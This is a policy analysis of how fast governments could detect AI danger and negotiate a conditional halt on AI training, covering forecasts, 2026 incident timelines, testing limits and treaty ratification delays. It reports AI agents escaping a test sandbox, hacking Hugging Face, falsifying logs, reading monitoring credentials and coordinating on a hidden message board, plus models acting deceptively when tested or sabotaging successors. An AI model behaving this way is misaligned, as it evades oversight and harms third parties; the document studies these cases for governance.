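The latest dates for artificial general intelligence come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would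 agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a one-in-five chance by 2039. A treaty may be needed earlier, because AI that could automate its own development might escape control long before it outperformed the best professionals in every office job. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in early May, while the survey was still open.

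In a smaller METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. These forecasts support the gradual view more directly than a median date of 2050 does because they are about speed, but they predate a year of fast progress.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examines the reasons behind such views, using interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the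 ideas to be harder to automate, which is consistent with the agents' failures a year later.

Sixteen interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The sample wasn't random, and one author did most of the interview coding alone, so the counts show which arguments researchers find persuasive but not how common each view is.

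One finding suggests that a gradual takeoff might not be visible to the public. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. The public could then see weaker products improve smoothly while the strongest systems stayed inside the companies. Other participants thought companies would need the revenue too badly to hold back their best models.

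### Why gradual progress may leave little warning

A gradual takeoff gives governments more time to act only if they can still change the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that the point of no return could come years before AI takes over, and even years before world output doubles within a four-year period. If he is right, the period that Christiano expects to serve as a warning might begin after that point.

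Kokotajlo's examples don't require a sudden jump in ability. In one, a developer has safely contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals and rivals are about to build their own. Too little time remains to convince the rivals of the danger, so the outcome is already settled even if the takeover takes years. In another, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously. He also allows that influence could decline over several years, with no identifiable last day.

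Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. They add that misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those of their developers, could sabotage the development of their successors. An institute could still be watching for the first dangerous model when an earlier one has already corrupted the process used to develop it.

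In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the economy comes to depend on weak AI systems, which earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. A halt to training would leave existing systems running, but it would hurt both companies whose investors are funding the next generation and customers who have planned around it. Each year of useful AI gives more people a reason to resist the halt, which would lengthen the activation lag.

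Suppose the point of no return is ten years away and the institutes reach their finding in year seven. With an activation lag of two years, training stops in year nine, but if dependence has lengthened the lag to four years, it stops in year eleven, a year too late.

Gradual progress also makes it hard to say when the treaty's condition holds. Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues were divided on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a large response. One pointed out that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger people care about. A benchmark score is easy to check but might mean little, and nobody knows how to measure something as meaningful as "autonomous self-improvement". Another participant expected that AI could pass a milestone such as automating its own research without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly.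 Almost all participants preferred some form of transparency, which would help institutes notice danger but wouldn't by itself stop a training run.

Real accelerations may mislead an institute as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves one part of the training process but the other parts limit overall progress. If two parts each account for half of the cost and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. An institute that called a halt during the spurt might look foolish a year later. Cunningham and colleagues also think it plausible that AI will accelerate first at narrow tasks such as optimising algorithms, with much slower gains in broader economic work, so national accounts could show almost no change while AI research was speeding up dramatically.

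*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes a smooth takeoff in which a global halt is politically impossible and superintelligence turns out to be somewhat nice, but nobody has fully solved alignment. It guesses that most biological humans would die 10 to 80 years later. That period doesn't count as warning time for a halt on training, because the systems that cause the deaths would already exist at its start.

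### Smaller failures as lessons

Gradualists reply that weaker systems will fail first, while people can still recover and learn. In Christiano's account, policymakers get time to understand AI and researchers can try different safety methods on real systems. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case for this path and reports that the case was stronger than expected. A possible example of such an early failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but people could still stop them.

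This reply depends on whether early failures resemble later ones. A weak system may break a rule clumsily, and engineers can fix that behaviour without learning how to catch a more capable system that hides what it is doing. People outside the company where the failure happened also have to learn from it, and governments have to act on that lesson before developers finish the next few models. Failures that cause little damage could even teach people that failures are tolerable.

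Christiano expected the transition to take only a few years and thought that people could easily "drop the ball" unless they prepared in advance. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion much more seriously than he does, but they give governments nearly the same advice, which is to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

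## From a sign of danger to an official finding

Evidence of danger can activate a treaty only once it reaches people with the authority to act on it. In the formula for the margin, D is the time this takes. It consists of four delays:

- *Noticing.* Someone sees the sign and realises that it matters.
- *Disclosing.* The company that saw it tells people outside.
- *Attributing.* Investigators work out which AI system was responsible and whether a person had told it to act that way.
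- *Deciding.* The safety institutes make their official finding, the trigger.

No conditional halt treaty exists yet, so nobody has measured how long institutes would take to decide. But there are dates for when the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed, disclosed and attributed.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an internal team had seen signs of trouble around May 26, more than six weeks earlier. The team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised among themselves, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

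On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of hacking skills and to the message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline that day and made some fixes, then resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By July 8, agents were on the internet again.

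The alarm worked in June, but staff misjudged what it meant, so a better alarm would not have helped much. They may have misjudged it because the test was supposed to make models hack things, which gave suspicious activity an innocent explanation. Information also didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response. A team had seen the agents' message board in May, but in early July those leaders still didn't realise that the agents' messages to each other were important. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

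Attribution also took longer than it might have. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After a separate alert on July 19, OpenAI's investigators found stolen login details and reported them to Hugging Face, which had already replaced some of them during its own investigation. The two companies realized only then, on July 20, that they were probably investigating the same incident. Attribution could easily have taken longer if Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, or if the victim had been a foreign government agency unwilling to share information.

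METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from July 7 to July 13. An institute deciding whether to stop AI training would also want an independent account of May and June, when OpenAI had its best chances to intervene.

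### How long other incidents took to surface

Other companies' models also took unauthorised actions in 2026, mostly during tests.

| Incident | Began | Later event | Days since it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face announces an attack, July 16 | 5 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI traces it to its own agents, July 20 | 9 |
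| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 | METR and Redwood publish their analysis, August 26 | 46 |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI tells the government, September 10 | 84 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April (earliest) | Anthropic discloses the breaches, July 30 | 91 to 120 |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | Google confirms it, about September 19 | 111 to 141 |
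| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July 18 | Anthropic discovers it, September 28 | 72 |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July 18 | Anthropic tells the police, October 7 | 81 |

The ranges allow for any starting day in the month. The dates for Hugging Face come mainly from OpenAI, and those for the false tip come from a Philadelphia police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The lags for Australia and Google are weaker evidence because they appear second-hand in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga.

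The Hugging Face incident came to light fastest because the victim noticed an intruder in its own systems. In Philadelphia, the tip about an unsolved murder ended up in spam, so the recipients had no reason to investigate. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but most of it was the 72 days before Anthropic noticed, and telling the police took another nine.

A reporting deadline would therefore have saved very little time. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If those 15 days run from discovery, Anthropic's nine days would have met the deadline. The bill also excludes incidents in structured testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

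Companies could probably do more by checking for breaches sooner. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* recounts that Anthropic found its three breaches when it reviewed transcripts of old cybersecurity tests. The lag in the table therefore depends on when Anthropic did its review, and is little evidence of how hard the breaches were to find. OpenAI reports that an automated system it already used in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions at Hugging Face.

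### What the lags say about a graver case

A more serious incident might surface faster. If an AI system shut down a hospital, people would notice within minutes, and a frightened company might call the government the same day. But MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that AI agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. In that case, even a quick report could come too late.

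A breach by a more capable system might also take much longer to surface, because a system that is better at hacking is probably better at hiding. The agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool. A more capable system might use such access to disable the monitoring.

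The table also includes only incidents that have been discovered. The lag for an undiscovered incident is still growing, so the typical lag across all incidents is probably longer than in the table. According to the TechRadar piece, four leading companies have disclosed roughly 30 incidents, while its author has counted more than 80.

None of these cases was a loss of control in the strict sense, since people could still shut the agents down. They provide some evidence about D but almost none about W, the warning time. As a rough illustration, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and nine to tell the police, and 37 days passed between OpenAI's attribution and the independent analysis. These delays add up to 118 days, almost four months, not counting the time any institute would need to reach a decision.

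In Chan and colleagues' example of an accelerating takeoff, that is less time than the first doubling of software quality takes, but more than the last four doublings combined. A delay that would be tolerable at the start of the takeoff could use up all the remaining warning time near its end.

### Reporting to governments

In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case that prompted this. An Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real website and submitted the form there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed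 them in October.

On October 16, NIST and two other federal agencies published guidance on such incidents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an outsider tricked the agent into acting, the guidance counts the action as instructed. This distinction is sensible for a treaty about loss of control, since a hijacked agent is still doing what some person wants, but it slows attribution. Investigators must find out which company's model was responsible and then work out who, if anyone, told it what to do.

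The guidance also asks companies to share information about control incidents and near-misses with the government, but this sharing is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Hoefer points out that companies may hesitate because a frank report of what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company as it could be in preventing the next incident.

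The same problem affects warnings between countries. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier said talks could cover what to do about uncontrollable autonomous agents.

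Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, thinks the US and Chinese governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be for one to tell the other. Without such rules, a government can pass on only what companies choose to tell it. An instant connection between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened the 84 days OpenAI took to tell Australia.

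### Why tests may warn late

Safety institutes would much rather discover dangers through tests than through incidents, but one difficulty is that models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR, for example, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR says its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

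If time horizons double every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in just over 13 months. METR couldn't reliably measure any of that growth with its current tasks. If a treaty set its threshold at 100 hours, the institutes wouldn't know when a model had crossed it, and they would have to build longer tasks or wait for some other sign.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could look safe until a company deploys it. It might also do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. Random measurement errors tend to cancel out if an institute runs more tests, but this error makes the model look safer than it is every time.

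Anthropic's three breaches involved the opposite mistake. According to TechRadar, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the machines were connected to the live internet. A model that believed its instructions might have thought it was attacking imaginary companies. It's hard to tell from this how the same model would treat systems it knew were real, so institutes could spend weeks arguing over what such an incident proves.

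Results also depend on the set-up. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. An institute could truthfully report either result. The lower figure better reflects what ordinary customers face, but the higher one may be closer to what happens inside a company, where researchers run models without those protections. If a treaty doesn't specify the set-up, countries are likely to dispute it when an institute wants to call a halt.

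### False alarms and missed alarms

Even a good test gives some wrong answers, so the institutes have to choose which kind of mistake they would rather make. Suppose they test 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 190 are safe. A low alarm threshold would miss fewer of the dangerous models but flag more of the safe ones, and a high threshold would do the opposite.

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
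|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 19 | 32% |
| High | 6 | 4 | 2 | 75% |

The low threshold catches three more dangerous models and causes 17 more needless halts. It is worth using if missing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as halting a safe one. Missing one seems far more than six times as bad when it could lead to a permanent loss of control.

However, about two-thirds of the alarms at the low threshold are false, and governments may stop obeying them. If they obey only half, the low threshold stops 4.5 dangerous models on average, fewer than the six that the high threshold would stop if governments obeyed every alarm. The low threshold does better only if governments obey more than two-thirds of its alarms.

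The institutes could instead keep the low threshold and require a second test to confirm the first. If the two tests' errors are independent, both will flag about eight of the 10 dangerous models and only about two of the 190 safe ones. This is more accurate than using the high threshold, but a second test that lasts six weeks adds six weeks to D. The second test also helps much less if the model can recognise both tests, because then the errors aren't independent.

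A report is far less burdensome than a halt, so it makes sense to require one on much weaker evidence. The federal guidance does something like this with near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. Reports of near-misses could also help institutes learn how often a given sign turns out to be harmless, which they need to know to choose a sensible threshold.

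### Was autumn 2026 a risk awareness moment?

Institutes may detect a danger long before governments are willing to take drastic action. Oliver Guest uses the term *risk awareness moment* for the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. Voters, legislators and leaders in different countries may reach this point at different times, and either a single accident or a gradual build-up of worry can bring it about.

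If a treaty is already in force, the institutes can issue their finding without waiting for this moment, though governments might still ignore them. If there is no treaty, serious negotiations probably can't begin until then, and Guest expects them to take years.

Some American politicians reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were involved. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. In November, House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post.

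Public opinion seems to have moved too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two, though, and someone who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion on losing control of AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus in the House, partly to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response.

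By the end of November, the proposals had become more ambitious. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. It also describes a legislative outline by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, and suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

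Very little of this was binding. The October guidance came 87 days after OpenAI's admission, and companies are free to ignore it. Tam notes in *United States* that the bills in Congress to require audits, incident reports or shutdown mechanisms had not yet become law, although California already required large developers to report critical incidents.

At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that AI needed care but that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control. The Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

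Guest's definition of a risk awareness moment requires only that extreme measures become possible, so one could have occurred even without new laws. A domestic shutdown power looks possible now, and some members of Congress want to go further. But a treaty halting training in both countries is a much more extreme measure than a power to shut down one company's system, and it needs a president willing to negotiate it. Autumn 2026 therefore looks like a risk awareness moment for part of Congress and perhaps for many voters, but not for the White House. Xi's position is harder to judge, since he risks little by calling for coordination, and doing so doesn't show that China would accept a halt.

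Trump has about two years left in office. Unless he changes his mind about a halt, the United States may not start negotiating one until 2029, whatever the safety institutes find before then.

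## Negotiating a treaty and bringing it into force

Even if the United States and China opened talks in 2029, they would need years to agree on a text and more years to make it binding. Political scientists have measured both delays for many kinds of treaty.

### From talks to a binding treaty

Diplomats first negotiate a text. States can then sign it, which signals support but usually doesn't oblige them to carry it out. They take on that obligation by ratifying it. A state that never signed can often join later by accession. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *International Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Law* lists both ratification and accession as usual ways to join.

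According to *A Guide to International Disarmament Law*, disarmament treaties with many members generally enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified them and a further period has passed. A few also require ratification by particular states. A government that joins on the first day may therefore wait years before the treaty binds anyone.

In the United States, the president sends a signed treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), senators can often debate whether to take up the treaty, and they can propose amendments to its text. They then vote on a resolution of ratification, which allows the president to ratify. Opponents can use these debates to delay the vote. An amendment that changes the deal needs the other country's agreement, so the Senate can in effect reopen the talks.

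China's delays seem to come less from the legislature than from strategic calculation and from bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies, according to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026).

### Guest's estimate of four years

In 2023, Oliver Guest estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for AI training runs. He took the average negotiating time for five classes of past agreement and gave each class a weight.

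| Class of agreement | Weight | Mean years | Weight × mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer states | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
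| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.54 |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each state without nuclear weapons negotiates its own safeguards agreement, which covers inspections, with the International Atomic Energy Agency. These agreements have a fifth of the weight in the average but contribute two-fifths of the total. Without them, the average falls to 3.3 years.

The safeguards agreements could arguably be left out, because Guest measured them differently. He counted from the day a country joined the NPT to the day its safeguards agreement came into force, which includes delays after signature that his figures for the other classes omit. Iran, for example, joined in February 1970 but did not conclude its agreement until 1974, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026). But these agreements also deal most directly with letting inspectors in, which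 a halt on AI training would probably require.

The last two classes use data on 168 negotiations from Simonelli (2011), *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*. They measure time from the first written proposal, which can come well before formal talks. The 4.5 years are therefore an average of three different measurements, and some agreements belong to more than one class. The average is good enough to show that such talks take years, but not precise enough for the decimal place to mean much.

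Guest then adjusted the figure for AI. He expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than their predecessors had, but thought they might also delay on purpose to learn which safety measures work before committing to any. His final estimate was four years from the risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.

He pictured a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases. His median and interval imply a less than 1% chance of a signature within 17 months, the length of the accelerating takeoff in Chan and colleagues' example. The chance is about 25% within three years and about 90% within seven. A treaty could still arrive in time for a short takeoff if leaders became alarmed several years before the takeoff started.

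All of this assumes that the two countries negotiate seriously and would eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of that at only about 40%, even if the public and policy elites in both countries were alarmed and advocates pushed hard for an agreement. He multiplied his guess of a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would settle on what they wanted from China by his guess of a 70% chance that serious talks would follow.

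The historical averages don't measure how often proposed agreements succeed, because they include only agreements that states reached. Guest looked hard for data on this success rate and found none.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, is pessimistic about the politics of a treaty. It argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. It thinks durable cooperation may come only in response to a crisis. Guest also thought alarm had to come first, so the two disagree mostly about how likely alarm is to be enough.

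### What makes talks shorter or longer

Trade talks are somewhat faster than the ones Guest examined. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long?* reports an average of 28 months for 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009, though the time varied widely. Trade negotiators can often settle a dispute by exchanging concessions. That would be harder in talks about a halt if one side thinks any training beyond the limit could be fatal.

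Giving a halt treaty an end date may shorten its negotiation. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff's *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. A likely reason is that negotiators fight harder over terms they will have to live with indefinitely. But governments may also put end dates in agreements that were easier to negotiate anyway, so adding one to a halt treaty might not halve the negotiating time.

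An end date could also defeat the purpose of a conditional treaty, which may not be triggered for years. A five-year agreement signed in 2030 would lapse in 2035, perhaps just as the evidence was becoming serious. Automatic renewal would reduce this risk, but negotiators who expect it have less reason to settle quickly.

### How long ratification takes

The largest study of ratification times, *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024), covers 350 multilateral treaties deposited with the United Nations since 1945. It estimates that a state takes about seven years on average to ratify a treaty, with 6.9 years under left-wing leaders and 7.4 under right-wing ones. Half of the ratifications in the data were still outstanding after about six years.

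Democracies ratified faster than other states, and ratification sped up after the Cold War. Parliamentary involvement and rivalries with other states slowed it down. Unexpectedly, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China, ratified faster than other countries.

These averages probably overstate the delay for an urgent treaty. Of the 350 treaties in the data, 74 deal with transport and communications, the largest group, and only 13 with disarmament. The averages also cover 163 countries, many of which had little reason to hurry. If a state joined after a treaty was in force, its delay was usually measured from the date the treaty opened for signature, even if the state had shown no interest until much later.

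In *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2025), Onderco and Vignoli found that states were slower to join disarmament treaties with strong obligations, but faster when the wording was precise and when the treaty delegated more to other bodies. Rivalries again caused delay. These findings suggest that a conditional halt would be ratified slowly, because it would impose a very strong obligation and the two parties are rivals. Defining the trigger precisely and letting the safety institutes decide whether it has been met might help.

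Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared the share of signatories that failed to ratify across 128 arms control agreements. They found no statistically significant difference in that share based on the number of verification measures, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, the share was slightly lower in agreements with more verification measures.

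Both results could be right, since one concerns how fast states ratify and the other whether they ratify at all. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues did their analysis at a two-day research event, and with 128 agreements they could easily have missed a modest effect. Their result is better evidence that strict inspections don't deter states than that treaty design is irrelevant.

Vignoli and Onderco's own explanation is domestic politics, based on earlier research and individual cases. The longer a signed treaty waits for ratification, the more likely a new government is to inherit it. Brazil signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under President Michel Temer, but they recount that ratification stopped under Jair Bolsonaro and resumed only under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

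Two countries making a treaty don't have to wait for dozens of others, but the treaty can still stall. *Delayed ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2013), a study of bilateral investment treaties, describes some that states ratified quickly and others that "languish in legal limbo".

### The US Senate

The American delay matters far more than the world average for a halt on AI training. *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that required the Senate's consent.

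| Stage | Mean | Standard deviation | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature until the president sends the treaty to the Senate | 1.8 years | About 4 years | 43 years |
| From then until the Senate consents | 2 years | About 4.5 years | 41 years |

The two averages add up to almost four years, but a few extreme cases raise both. Kelley and Pevehouse don't give medians. If each delay is roughly lognormal, the means and standard deviations imply a median of about nine months for the first stage and ten months for the second. About a quarter of the treaties never completed both stages.

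Kelley and Pevehouse argue that many treaties stall even when enough senators support them, because they use up time and political capital. Few voters care about most treaties, and a handful of opponents can make the Senate spend days on one. A president with many allies in Congress would rather pass domestic laws. In their data, increasing the president's share of seats by one standard deviation lengthened the first stage by nearly 25%, or about a year.

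That explanation gives some reason to expect the Senate to act faster on a halt treaty after a frightening incident, because few domestic bills would seem more important. It has acted quickly before. In March 2003, the United States signed protocols admitting new members to NATO, and the Senate consented by May. But those protocols enlarged an alliance that the United States already led and didn't require any American company to give up its main product.

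Urgency doesn't remove the Senate's two-thirds requirement either. If all 100 senators vote, AI companies could block a treaty by persuading 34 of them. The Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

### How entry-into-force clauses cause delay

A treaty's terms can delay its entry into force for years after the first states ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its text required a wait of 180 days after the 65th ratification. The 65th state ratified at the end of October 1996, so the convention entered into force in April 1997, more than four years after it opened. Congress passed the statute applying it to American companies after that.

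The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a stricter clause, under which it can enter into force only once 44 named states have all ratified it. It opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

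The clause gives named states so much power because all of them have to ratify. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of ratifying within six years, as in Vignoli and Onderco's data, and states decide independently. A treaty that needs any 20 of 40 signatories has a somewhat better than even chance of reaching that number within six years. One that needs 10 named states has a chance of about one in a thousand. In reality, states influence one another, which improves the odds if they encourage each other to join and worsens them if each waits for its rival.

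Governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in about four weeks of meetings between March and July 2017. The treaty needed 50 ratifications, which took until October 2020, and then a 90-day wait until January 2021, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Because any 50 states could bring it into force, it took effect without binding any of the states with nuclear weapons, all of which had boycotted the talks.

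A halt that entered into force without the United States or China would be useless in the same way. The sensible compromise is probably to name the very few countries where developers could train dangerous models and require only their ratification. Each would still have a veto, but a halt couldn't work against their will anyway.

How many countries must ratify a treaty seems to matter less than which ones do. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, by the intellectual property nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, covers 50 agreements. The 29 on intellectual property required a median of five ratifications and took a median of 3.6 years to enter into force. The other 21 required a median of 20 ratifications but took a median of 1.9 years. The sample is small and doesn't appear to be random, so it's weak evidence of how long treaties typically take, but a low threshold clearly doesn't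 guarantee quick entry into force.

The waiting period after the last ratification, which gives governments time to prepare, is easier to shorten because negotiators can set it to any length. A 90-day wait would matter little if the treaty were concluded years before a takeoff, but near the end of the takeoff in Chan and colleagues' example, software quality doubles about four times in 90 days.

### Would a signed halt take effect within six months?

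Guest expected little delay after signature, arguing that frightened governments would start to honour the terms almost immediately, perhaps even during the talks as a sign of good faith. He gave a 70% chance that the agreement would be fully in force, or at least mostly followed informally, within six months of signing. He thought two more months of study might move this figure to anywhere between 40% and 80%.

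Six months looks too optimistic as a forecast of legal entry into force. The two nuclear and chemical weapons treaties that did enter into force took between three and a half and a little over four years. Even New START, a bilateral treaty that President Barack Obama badly wanted, took longer than six months. He and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, on April 8, 2010. It was still before the Senate on December 9 (Spalding and Leutheuser, 2010, *Treaty Ratification During Lame Duck Sessions*) and entered into force the following February.

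Guest's forecast also counts informal compliance, which is easier to defend because states sometimes follow agreements they haven't ratified. Kelley and Pevehouse mention that the United States takes part in and complies with the Convention on Biological Diversity without being a member.

A government can informally comply with an unratified treaty only in matters it controls. It can stop testing its own weapons the day it signs. But private companies train most frontier models, so a president who wants to honour an unratified halt has to persuade them to stop or find an existing law that lets the government make them. Guest's argument about motivated governments doesn't establish that companies would obey.

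He also noted that implementation could take much longer than he expected if countries didn't trust each other enough to stop without rigorous inspections and those inspections were complex to set up. He assumed that negotiators would have solved this problem before signing, but he hadn't examined how long past inspection systems took to establish. Chatham House's account of the dispute over access to model weights suggests that both conditions hold for the United States and China. A 70% chance therefore seems too high unless the two governments have built and tested the inspections beforehand.

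### Executive agreements

The United States can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by concluding an *executive agreement*, which is as binding as a treaty under international law. The president can make some of these alone. Others, called congressional-executive agreements, need approval from both houses of Congress, usually by simple majority. Guest thought it at least 40% likely that any AI agreement would initially be less formal than a treaty.

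A president acting alone can make an international agreement very quickly. A 1972 law required the State Department to send such agreements to Congress within 60 days after they entered into force, and the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* reports that administrations routinely missed that deadline. The United States could therefore be bound internationally to a halt before most members of Congress had seen the text.

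The Paris climate agreement shows that bypassing the Senate can bring an agreement into force faster but also make it easier to abandon. It opened for signature in April 2016 and entered into force that November, partly because Barack Obama joined without asking the Senate. Donald Trump then withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was even less formal. Its negotiators avoided a Senate vote by making it a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it too.

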